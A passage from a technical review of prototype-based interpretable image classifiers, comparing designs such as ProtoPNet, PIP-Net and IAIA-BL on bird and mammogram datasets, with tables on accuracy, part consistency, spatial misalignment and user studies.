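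*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) had already introduced ProtoTree, a decision tree that cut the number of prototypes by a factor of ten. Each branching point has one prototype, and the image goes one way if the prototype is present and the other if it is absent. A user can follow a single path to a species without adding up scores. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path may consist mostly of absent prototypes. A tree could classify a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, but many other birds lack them too.

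The table gives the results Rymarczyk and colleagues collected for CUB. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet, and TesNet requires a class's prototypes to be nearly at right angles to one another.

| Network | Backbone | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5% |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3% |
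| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 82.7% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 202 | 82.2% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 202 | 85.5% |

Rymarczyk and colleagues call ProtoPool the most accurate of these models on birds, but that ranking depends on a backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. With ResNet-34, TesNet was more accurate. Still, ProtoPool was at least as accurate as ProtoPNet with an eighth of the prototypes, so most of ProtoPNet's prototypes were unnecessary.

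### Several patches for one prototype

A viewer can't tell from a single patch which of its properties the network compares. If a prototype shows a red throat, the match could depend on the colour, the shape of the neck or the texture of the feathers. The problem is worse when classes share prototypes. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows a ProtoPool explanation in which the head of a brown thrasher supposedly resembles the blue head of a barn swallow.

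ProtoConcepts turns each prototype from a point into a ball with a centre and a radius. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so all the training patches inside it illustrate the prototype equally well, and projection is no longer necessary. One loss term pulls several prototypes of the right class, not just the closest, towards each training image, so that each ball contains more patches. Another keeps the radii small, so that the patches in a ball have something in common.

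Replacing points with balls left accuracy about the same. For example, ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone scored 78.0% with points and 77.9% with balls. However, accuracy can depend on the balls' starting radius. In a ProtoPool with a starting radius of 4.0, only about 61 of the 202 balls contained any training patches, and accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 81.5% once Ma and colleagues discarded the empty ones. At 4.5, about 188 balls contained patches and accuracy held at 85.2%.

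The extra patches can correct a misreading. ProtoPNet's prototype for the male ruby-throated hummingbird shows a red throat, the feature a field guide would mention. The patches of the corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype suggest a broader concept of a grey head and its transition to the body, with red or grey on the throat. The two prototypes come from different networks, so this doesn't prove that the red was irrelevant to ProtoPNet's prototype, but it shows how easily a viewer could overinterpret a single patch.

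Ma and colleagues also tested whether people could use the prototypes to identify the network's prediction. For each of ten test photographs, crowd workers saw prototypes for the two classes to which the network gave the highest probabilities. They weren't shown the probabilities and had to say which class the network had predicted. They were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's explanations, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts. The test used only ten photographs, and the task was hard because the two most likely species often look alike. Even so, the result is bad for ProtoPNet, whose explanations are supposed to show why the network chose one species over another.

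### Redundant prototypes and better backbones

No term in ProtoPNet's loss makes the ten prototypes of a class differ from one another. The cluster cost is low as long as some prototype of the class is close to some patch of the image. If the head is the best evidence for a species, ten prototypes of the head are a good solution, because all their similarities add to that species' score.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measured how often this happens. For each test image, they drew a box of fixed size around the peak of each prototype of the correct class. They computed the overlap of every pair of boxes as the shared area divided by the combined area. Their distinctiveness score is 1 minus the average overlap. Boxes scattered over the background would also score well, so they added a second measure, the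 share of the bird that the prototypes together cover.

They retrained the earlier designs on DINOv2, a large vision network whose training used no labels and whose features separate object parts well. With five prototypes per class, the results on CUB were:

| Network | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| TesNet | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| ProtoPool | 89.6% | 89.9% |
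| Zhu and colleagues | 94.5% | 90.8% |

ProtoPNet's boxes overlapped by 88% on average, so its five prototypes marked nearly the same region. The new backbone, DINOv2, may be partly responsible. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, ProtoPNet on DINOv2 mostly highlights the background, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it highlighted mainly heads, wings and feet with the older backbones. The problem barely shows in ProtoPNet's accuracy, which is less than three points below the best.

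Zhu and colleagues' own prototypes are non-parametric, meaning that each is a running average of the image patches assigned to it and isn't adjusted by gradients. The method first removes background patches, then assigns each remaining patch of a class to one of that class's prototypes. The assignment maximizes total similarity while giving each prototype about the same number of patches, so the prototypes can't all represent the head.

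These prototypes classify 78% of the test images correctly before any further training of the backbone. The method then freezes the prototypes and trains a few added layers, with a loss that pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype and away from the others. Without the even assignment, the prototypes reached only 9% accuracy. Without the pulling loss, accuracy stayed at 91%, but distinctiveness dropped from 97% to 80%. A drawback is that a prototype averaged from many patches can be shown only through its nearest neighbours in the training data, whereas projection had made each prototype identical to a training patch.

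The backbone seems to affect accuracy more than the design does. On the larger DINOv2 network, all the designs that Zhu and colleagues tested were between 87% and 91% accurate. Plain ProtoPNet with this backbone scored about eight points higher than the best single ProtoPNet of 2018, although the set-ups also differ in other ways. A new design's accuracy on CUB is therefore hard to interpret unless the designs it is compared with used the same backbone.

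### Designs of 2025 and 2026

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still describes all the part-based networks it compares as following the same steps. They compute a feature map, then a similarity map for each prototype, and classify the image from the highest values in those maps. Recent designs mostly change how the network obtains or displays its prototypes.

*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) returns to comparing whole images. Its network compares a photograph with vectors from a few training images per class, so a user has fewer comparisons to check. It uses a B-cos backbone, whose computation for any given input reduces to multiplication by one matrix, so the contribution of every pixel can be calculated exactly. Wolf and colleagues chose this backbone because ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity maps can highlight the wrong part of a photograph. They prove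 that their explanations satisfy a set of mathematical axioms and report accuracy competitive with ordinary networks on dog breeds, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) repairs prototypes after training by splitting those that respond to more than one part. On CUB, a heuristic selected ten such prototypes, including one that responded to both the head and the wing. Splitting them raised their purity, a measure of how consistently a prototype responds to the same part, from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

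At least four more designs appeared in 2026. *ProtoQuant* (2026) quantises prototypical parts, *ProtoSSL* (2026) pretrains prototype models without labels, and *Diverse by Design* (2026) constrains the architecture to get more varied prototypes. *OPAL* (2026) takes TesNet's idea further by using prototypes of equal length at right angles to one another. When two of OPAL's components were removed, one that makes prototypes compete for each location and the max-pooling step, accuracy fell only slightly, but the prototypes became markedly less consistent about which part of the bird they matched and less stable when noise was added to the image. Measuring this requires annotations of where the parts are, which only one of the paper's five datasets, CUB, had.

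## Testing learned prototypes against annotated object parts

When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, they looked up the image patches closest to a few of its prototypes. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, they were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. The researchers concluded that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing.

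A few examples can't establish whether 2,000 prototypes correspond to object parts, but CUB's annotations make it possible to check them all. Annotators marked the positions of up to 15 body parts in each photograph, such as the back, the breast, an eye and a leg. ProtoPNet and most of its successors don't train on these points, so the points can serve as an independent test.

### Consistency and stability

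Huang, Xue and colleagues used the annotated part points to define two scores in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). Their method enlarges a prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph, as ProtoPNet does, and centres a 72 by 72 pixel box on the highest value. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and every part whose point lies inside it counts as matched.

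Let $o_i^{(j)}(x)$ be 1 if the box of prototype $j$ on image $x$ contains part $i$, and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over all test images of the prototype's species gives $a_i^{(j)}$, the share of images in which the box contains part $i$. A prototype is consistent if this share is at least 0.8 for some part. The consistency score is the share of the $M$ prototypes that are consistent:

$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \max_i a_i^{(j)} \ge 0.8 \Big\}$$

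Suppose a tern prototype's box contains the beak in 27 of 30 test photographs. The share is 0.9, so the prototype is consistent. If the box contains the beak in 15 photographs and the tail in the other 15, the highest share is 0.5, so the prototype is inconsistent.

For the stability score, Huang and colleagues add random noise $\xi$ to each test image and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts:

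$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|I_j|} \sum_{x \in I_j} \mathbb{1}\big\{ o^{(j)}(x) = o^{(j)}(x + \xi) \big\}$$

where $I_j$ is the set of test images of prototype $j$'s species.

Both scores are rather coarse. A box on a bird's head usually contains several points, so a prototype can shift between the beak and the eye and still count as consistent. A prototype for legs counts as inconsistent if branches hide the legs in more than a fifth of the photographs. A prototype that always matches empty sky is never consistent but can be perfectly stable, because its box contains no parts with or without the noise.

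The results with a ResNet-34 backbone were:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency score was between 15.1% and 31.6% on the five backbones tested, so most of its prototypes don't stay on one part. This doesn't flatly contradict Chen and colleagues, who looked at the closest patches in the whole dataset. The consistency score uses the best match in every test photograph of the species, however weak. But a user who asks for an explanation of a new photograph is also shown that photograph's best match, even if it is weak.

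More accurate networks generally had higher scores, and ProtoPNet was better at classifying species with more consistent prototypes. Huang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. Higher accuracy did not always come with higher consistency, though. ProtoPool with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist reached 85.5% accuracy but only 34.6% consistency, well below the consistency of the less accurate TesNet in the table.

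Their own network is a modified ProtoPNet, still trained only on species labels. They first replaced the distance-based similarity with TesNet's inner product, added a loss term that pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles to each other, and changed some training settings. These fairly simple changes account for most of the gain, raising consistency on ResNet-34 from 15.1% to 52.9%.

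Next they replaced the final linear layer, which penalises a chipping-sparrow wing prototype for also matching the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. The new layer removes this penalty by computing each species' score as a weighted average of the similarities to that species' own prototypes. Consistency rose to 67.5%.

The last change makes the later layers retain more information about where things are in the photograph. A loss term penalises large differences between how similar any two grid positions are in an early layer and how similar they are in the last one. This added another three points.

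### PIP-Net: grouping patches before using the labels

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) blame the problem on training that pulls all images of a class towards the same prototypes. Their example is clip art in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network could solve this task with a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs, since both indicate the same class.

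PIP-Net therefore learns which patches belong together before it uses any class labels. The backbone outputs one number per prototype at each grid position, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities $z_{h,w}$ that the patch belongs to each prototype. For pretraining, the method creates two versions of every image by applying different distortions that wouldn't change what a person sees in it. The loss is

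$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \log\big(z'_{h,w} \cdot z''_{h,w}\big)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, and $z'$ and $z''$ belong to the two versions. The loss is zero only if both versions of every patch put all their probability on the same prototype. The network could also achieve this by assigning every patch in every image to a single prototype, so a second term pushes each prototype to appear at least once in every batch.

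After pretraining, PIP-Net adds the classification error to the loss and connects prototypes to classes through a linear layer with non-negative weights, most of them zero. On CUB, using the newer ConvNeXt backbone, it reached 84.3% accuracy with 495 prototypes, about four of which supported the predicted species in any one image.

Nauta and colleagues measure purity with the same part annotations. For each prototype, they take the ten most similar images, cut out the matching 32-by-32-pixel patch from each, and compute how often the patches contain the same part. With ResNet backbones, average purity on the test images was 0.65 for PIP-Net, 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. With ConvNeXt, PIP-Net's purity was 0.93. Changing PIP-Net's backbone made a larger difference than switching between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet.

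Pretraining alone gave a purity of only 0.60 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet. Adding the species labels increased purity a lot, so labels don't seem harmful as long as the pretraining losses are kept.

Purity is an easier test than consistency because it uses only the ten best matches. The *OPAL* paper (2026) reports that PIP-Net has a consistency of only 49.8%, although its stability of 89.7% is the highest in that comparison. Some impure prototypes may still make sense to people. Nauta and colleagues mention prototypes for a colour, such as "anything bright blue", which body-part annotations could not confirm.

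### Whether the highlighted pixels are the ones that count

Consistency and purity measure whether the highlighted region contains the same part in each image, not whether that part caused the network to match the prototype. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on CUB.

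In the first experiment, the researchers started from a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then searched for noise, too faint for people to notice, that would move the match to the bird's stomach. In the examples they show, the head prototype matched the stomach with high similarity, and the network still classified the bird correctly. To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five strongest matches to another patch in 200 images. At least one match could be moved in 99.5% of the images with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

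Specially crafted noise can fool almost any neural network, so this result isn't very surprising, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. Their second experiment is harder to dismiss. They heavily compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEGs, as could happen if a dataset came from two sources, and the compression became a confound. With ResNet-34, accuracy was 82.1% on test images compressed in the same way and 46.1% on the uncompressed originals. Similarities to the prototypes also dropped sharply, although the images looked nearly the same.

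A user would have seen a prototypical head beside a matching head, with no sign that the match depended on compression artefacts. Part annotations would not have revealed this dependence either, because the box was on the head. Randomly compressing half of all training images, regardless of species, largely fixed the problem. Accuracy was then 76.6% and 77.7% on the two versions of the test set.

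The evidence can also lie outside the highlighted region, because each cell of ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid depends on more than the 32 by 32 pixels under it. A convolutional layer computes each vector from a block of neighbouring vectors in the previous layer, often 3 by 3. The receptive field, which is the part of the photograph that can influence a vector, therefore grows with every layer. Once neighbouring vectors are 32 pixels apart, as they are in the 7 by 7 grid, each further 3 by 3 layer widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. Four such layers widen it by more than the width of the photograph, so a match on a tern's head can depend partly on the water at the bottom of the picture.

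Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much a prototype's match depends on pixels outside the region it highlights. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, searching for the change that weakened the match most. If the match depended only on pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

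The table shows the results with ResNet-34. The box shift is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes (shared area divided by combined area).

| Network | Shift of the box | Loss of similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

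ProtoPNet's similarity fell by almost a quarter even though the pixels shown as evidence did not change. The search looks for the worst case, so ordinary differences in background probably matter less. With VGG-16, which has a smaller receptive field, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0%. TesNet remained robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special loss terms, and they suspect that its inner-product similarity is the main reason. Huang and colleagues adopted the same similarity for other reasons.

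Sacha and colleagues also propose a fix that needs no annotations. During training, the network processes each image a second time with everything outside a prototype's region masked, and a loss term penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. Random rectangles of the training images are also covered with grey or noise. The two changes together reduced ProtoPNet's loss of similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% without lowering accuracy, although the second pass made training about 40% longer. ProtoPool's loss of similarity fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%.

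### What people can do with prototypes

Agreement with annotated parts would matter less if people could use the explanations anyway. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants, using ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

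In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues present both figures as findings about visual explanations in general. For the two prototype networks, they also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings differed from the networks' similarity scores.

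Participants nevertheless preferred a model with explanations. They would switch to one without them only if it was between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate, which is a lot of accuracy to give up for explanations that helped them so little in spotting errors.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticise *HIVE* for covering only two prototype networks on one dataset, relying on fine-grained ratings that people interpret differently, and hiding the similarity values that the networks use. They also object that ProtoPNet's rectangles can mislead. In one example, the similarity map highlights scattered bits of background, but the rectangle around them includes the object and so looks like a sensible prototype. Their study covers six prototype networks and three datasets. They outline the strongly activated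 area instead of drawing a rectangle, and ask workers to choose the better of two prototypes instead of rating them.

Outlining a region more accurately doesn't show which of its properties produced the match. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, still lists this as an open problem. It recommends changing one property in the image, such as the colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. Such a test depends on the network's behaviour, unlike a name that another model gives the prototype afterwards.

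### Recent scores

The *OPAL* paper compares the consistency and stability of designs up to 2026 on CUB. It takes ProtoPNet's scores from the ResNet-152 results of Huang and colleagues but omits TesNet and Huang and colleagues' own network. The table below adds both from the same results.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| TesNet | 48.6% | 60.0% |
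| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| *OPAL* | 50.5% | 75.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |

LucidPPN, from 2025, tries to separate colour from shape. It has the highest consistency in the table, but it is trained with part masks generated by another network, so its score doesn't show how consistent prototypes can be without part supervision. Huang and colleagues' network reached about the same consistency without masks, though on different backbones (70.6% on ResNet-34 and 72.0% on DenseNet-161). Judging by these scores, consistency has improved little since 2022.

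Without max-pooling and competition between its prototypes, *OPAL* scored only 40.3% on consistency and 65.1% on stability. The paper calls the patch under the winning grid cell the exact evidence for a prototype's contribution. The cell's vector is the exact evidence, but the pixels shown to the user may not be, because the cell's receptive field can extend far beyond the patch.

*Tell me why* (2025) applies both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with exact annotations of five parts. It also points out that the prototypes displayed in an explanation often account for less than half of the final score, so even prototypes that match the right parts could leave out most of the reason for a prediction. The paper proposes printing the displayed prototypes' share of the score next to them.

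Species labels alone can therefore produce prototypes that mostly stay on one body part, but not reliably. Consistency ranges from 10% for ProtoTree to about 70% for the best network, and it depends heavily on the similarity function and the backbone. The compression experiment showed that a prototype can match the right part for the wrong reason, and consistency can't detect this because it only measures agreement about location.

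## IAIA-BL: training prototypes against a radiologist's markings

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used an expert's markings during training in *IAIA-BL*, a ProtoPNet for mammograms (breast X-rays). Huang and colleagues used part annotations only to test prototypes after training.

### The task and the first attempt

Radiologists judge a mass in the breast partly by its margin, or edge. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has thin spikes (spicules) and often indicates cancer. IAIA-BL first classifies the margin and then predicts from the three margin scores whether the mass is malignant. Barnett and colleagues argue that a probability of malignancy alone would be of little use. Radiologists recommend a biopsy whenever the probability is above 2%, so they would do the same at 5% as at 95%. But they can check a margin type against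 the image.

The dataset has 1,136 images of masses from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. Radiologists drew a box around every mass, one of them labelled the margins, and tissue samples showed which masses were malignant. Barnett and colleagues left out two margin types, one because it was rare and the other because it is a poor indicator of malignancy. This left 516 images, 78 of them for testing.

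An ordinary ProtoPNet, the first model tried, had high validation accuracy, but its prototypes showed that it was using the wrong evidence. Some prototypes for spiculated margins contained only healthy tissue, so the network was calling a mass spiculated because the image contained tissue that resembled this healthy tissue. ProtoPNet's loss allows this because any patch that helps to separate the classes can become a prototype. The validation images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so a confound in the training images would probably have helped the network classify the validation images too.

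In a preliminary test on a public dataset, the AUROC for recognising spiculated margins was only 0.64 when images were cropped tightly around the mass, against 0.80 with 100 extra pixels on each side. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Barnett and colleagues suspect that the tight crops cut off information about the margin. The comparison doesn't rule out that the wider crops also let in more confounds. The team kept the surroundings and instead restricted where the prototypes could match.

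### The fine-annotation loss

A radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, with circles around the most prominent features and lines along the rest. The mask $m_i$ for image $i$ is 0 at the marked pixels and 1 everywhere else. Let $A_{ij}$ be the activation map of prototype $j$, which is its grid of similarities enlarged to the size of the image. The added loss is

$$\text{Fine} = \sum_{i \in D'} \Big( \sum_{j:\ \text{class}(p_j) = y_i} \| m_i \odot A_{ij} \|_2 \; + \sum_{j:\ \text{class}(p_j) \neq y_i} \| A_{ij} \|_2 \Big)$$

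where $D'$ is the set of annotated images, $y_i$ is the margin type, $\odot$ multiplies two maps pixel by pixel, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The first inner sum covers prototypes of the image's own class and penalises them for activating outside the marked region. The second covers all other prototypes and penalises them for activating anywhere in the image.

Take an image of a spiculated mass that is only 2 by 2 pixels, with the spicules in the top left pixel:

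$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad m = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad m \odot A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $A$ belongs to a spiculated prototype, the penalty excludes the activation of 3 on the spicules and is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$. If $A$ belongs to a circumscribed prototype, the penalty includes every pixel and is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.74$.

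Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*, a shorter paper on the same network, give the full loss as

$$\text{classification error} + 0.8\,\text{Clst} + 0.08\,\text{Sep} + 0.001\,\text{Fine}$$

The weight of 0.001 has more effect than its size suggests, because it multiplies a large norm. The real images are 224 by 224 pixels, so an activation of 1 at every pixel already gives a norm of 224.

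This penalty, like that of Ross and colleagues, only reduces activation in the wrong places. A prototype that never activates receives no penalty, so the classification error and the cluster cost are needed to keep prototypes matching something. A prototype also does not have to cover the whole marked region, because the feature that distinguishes a margin type may appear on only part of the margin.

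The second inner sum is harder to justify for masses with mixed margins. Barnett and colleagues show a mass that is labelled indistinct but has a well-defined left edge, which the circumscribed prototypes match. If this were an annotated training image, the loss would penalise this match, though a radiologist might accept it.

Besides the 30 marked images, IAIA-BL was trained on images that had only a box around the mass. Each training batch combined 10 marked images with 75 of these, for which the loss penalised activation outside the box. The method therefore needs few detailed markings but many boxes. Bontempelli and colleagues later compared it with feedback on whole prototypes, which requires neither markings nor boxes.

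### Averaging the strongest matches

ProtoPNet scores a prototype by its single best match in the image, while IAIA-BL averages the $k$ best matches. In the 2 by 2 example, the maximum is 3 and the average of the top two is 2.5. The actual IAIA-BL network has a 14 by 14 grid, finer than the 7 by 7 grid of the bird networks, and averages the top 9 of its 196 similarities, about 5%. The cluster and separation costs also use the average of the $k$ smallest distances.

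Averaging over nine patches suits the task because a margin runs around the mass. It may also make training more stable, because all nine patches affect the update. With max-pooling, only one patch per prototype does, and a small change in the network can make a different patch the best match.

### Results

Barnett and colleagues measured how well the prototypes follow the markings using activation precision, the share of the top 5% of pixels in a prototype's activation map that lies in the marked region. For comparison, they trained the original ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16, which is also IAIA-BL's backbone. VGG-16 has no prototypes, so they measured its precision on heat maps from two post-hoc methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

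| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Agreement with the radiologist's margin labels (Cohen's κ) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Activation precision, whole mass | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 and 0.53 |
| Activation precision, marked margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 and 0.24 |
| Malignancy (AUROC) | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |

IAIA-BL classified margins about as well as the ordinary network. Its advantage over ProtoPNet is uncertain because, with 78 test images, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.905 to 0.996 for IAIA-BL and 0.848 to 0.974 for ProtoPNet). The difference in activation precision is much clearer. Almost all of IAIA-BL's strongest activation fell within the mass, compared with about half of ProtoPNet's.

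Precision on the marked margin was only 0.41, so most of the strongest activation was still off the lines the radiologist drew. The grid is probably part of the reason, because its cells are 16 pixels wide and can't follow a thin line.

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Barnett and colleagues note that 0.74 is higher than the agreement between radiologists in earlier studies, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. This comparison favors the network because it trained on one radiologist's labels and could learn that person's habits, an advantage two radiologists don't have.

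For malignancy, the network takes a weighted sum of the three margin scores, with weights of −16 for circumscribed, −10 for indistinct and +6 for spiculated, and converts it to a probability. It learns these weights last, with everything else frozen, so the malignancy labels can't change what the margin scores mean. Restricting the prediction to three numbers seems to have reduced performance only slightly, since a VGG-16 that could use the whole image did only slightly better, though the intervals are again wide. Radiologists who estimated the probability of malignancy reached 0.91. They had more information than the network but used monitors below medical standard.

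The comparison with ProtoPNet doesn't isolate the effect of the markings, because IAIA-BL also changed the pooling. The tuning runs are more informative, because Barnett and colleagues varied the weight on the fine-annotation loss and tested each version on the validation images. Versions with a weight of 0 had lower activation precision, but two of them were among the three with the highest AUROC. Doubling the weight from 0.001 to 0.002 reduced AUROC. Barnett and colleagues say the loss improved both performance and explanations, but these runs clearly support only the claim about explanations. Any gain in accuracy over ProtoPNet probably came mostly from the pooling. Dembinsky and colleagues found similar results with heat maps.

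The markings didn't prevent duplicates either. Four of the 15 prototypes were duplicates, and removing them lowered AUROC by 0.004. In a variant that could take prototypes only from the 30 marked images, AUROC before pruning rose from 0.955 to 0.965, but eight of the 15 prototypes were duplicates.

### Later medical networks

*FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, reports that IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the margin, sometimes the entire mass, so a radiologist still had to work out which aspect of the margin mattered. The new network compares prototypes with feature maps at several resolutions, up to 56 by 56, and has an extra class for images without a mass. Some of the new prototypes highlight small stretches of the margin, but the average AUROC fell to 0.88, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger network being harder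 to train.

Prototypes for indistinct margins often activated outside the mass, even though the loss penalised this. Yang and colleagues suggest that the soft boundary of an indistinct margin also occurs in healthy tissue. If so, a mask can't fully solve the problem, because a prototype that has correctly learned to detect soft boundaries will also activate on healthy tissue that has them.

IAIA-BL's dataset is private, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) notes, so other groups can't easily repeat the experiment. That thesis lists several newer medical prototype networks, including MAProtoNet for brain tumours in 3D MRI scans. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) applied the plain ProtoPNet to breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a 3D picture. The team had only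 200 scans from 101 patients. They cropped each slice to the box around the lesion, which removes most of the surroundings without a special loss. After training, two radiologists assessed the results. The network told benign from cancerous lesions with an accuracy of 0.70.

### What the mask leaves open

The fine-annotation loss controls where a prototype activates, but not which property of that region produces the match. A spiculated prototype might respond to the shape of the spicules, their brightness, or an image artefact that is strongest along edges, and the penalty would be the same.

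Even the control over location is incomplete, because each vector in the 14 by 14 grid has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, and the whole image is only 224 pixels wide. A match on the margin can therefore still depend on the density of the tissue around it. Barnett and colleagues describe activation precision as the share of the information used that comes from the relevant region, but it only measures where the activation is located.

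The researchers did not change the pixels outside the mask to see whether the similarities stayed the same. The test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so results on them could not show whether the network had stopped using confounds. Barnett and colleagues suggest trying the loss on datasets with known confounds, which would be a much better test.

### Masks from another network

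Two later designs get their masks automatically instead of from an expert. Each also deals with one of the gaps that IAIA-BL leaves.

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture in what a prototype responds to. One branch of the network receives the photograph only in grey, so its prototypes can't use hue. A second branch receives a 28 by 28 version in colour and processes every pixel separately, so it can't recognise shapes. The network multiplies the two branches' similarity maps. A user can then see, for example, that a bird's head matches a prototype well in shape and texture but poorly in colour.

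The masks come from PDiscoNet, a network that learns to divide objects into parts from class labels alone. For an image of class $y$, the loss compares the grey branch's map for each part $k$ with the mask $T^k$:

$$L_D = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{BCE}\big(Z^{k,y}, T^k\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which here is low only if the map is close to 1 inside the part and close to 0 outside it, so unlike IAIA-BL's loss, it rewards maps that fill the mask. The loss also gives every class a prototype for the same part, so users can compare the heads of two species directly. Increasing the weight of $L_D$ improved the overlap with the masks but eventually reduced accuracy. Leaving $L_D$ out also reduced accuracy considerably, so the masks helped the predictions more clearly than in IAIA-BL.

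Pach and colleagues tested how well LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture by randomly shifting the hues in CUB photographs while keeping the brightness constant. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%, while LucidPPN's grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. In a study, 60 crowd workers had to identify which of two classes the network had predicted. Those who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw PIP-Net's. The method can't yet separate shape from texture, and separating out colour wouldn't help with mammograms, which are greyscale.

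*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) limits the receptive field by cropping the image before it enters the network, instead of using masks in the loss. A segmentation model divides the photograph into regions, and the method cuts out a box around each region, enlarges it and passes it through the network separately. Each prototype is compared with one vector per box, so pixels outside the box can't affect the match. This gives a stronger guarantee about location than a penalty can, although the box still includes some background.

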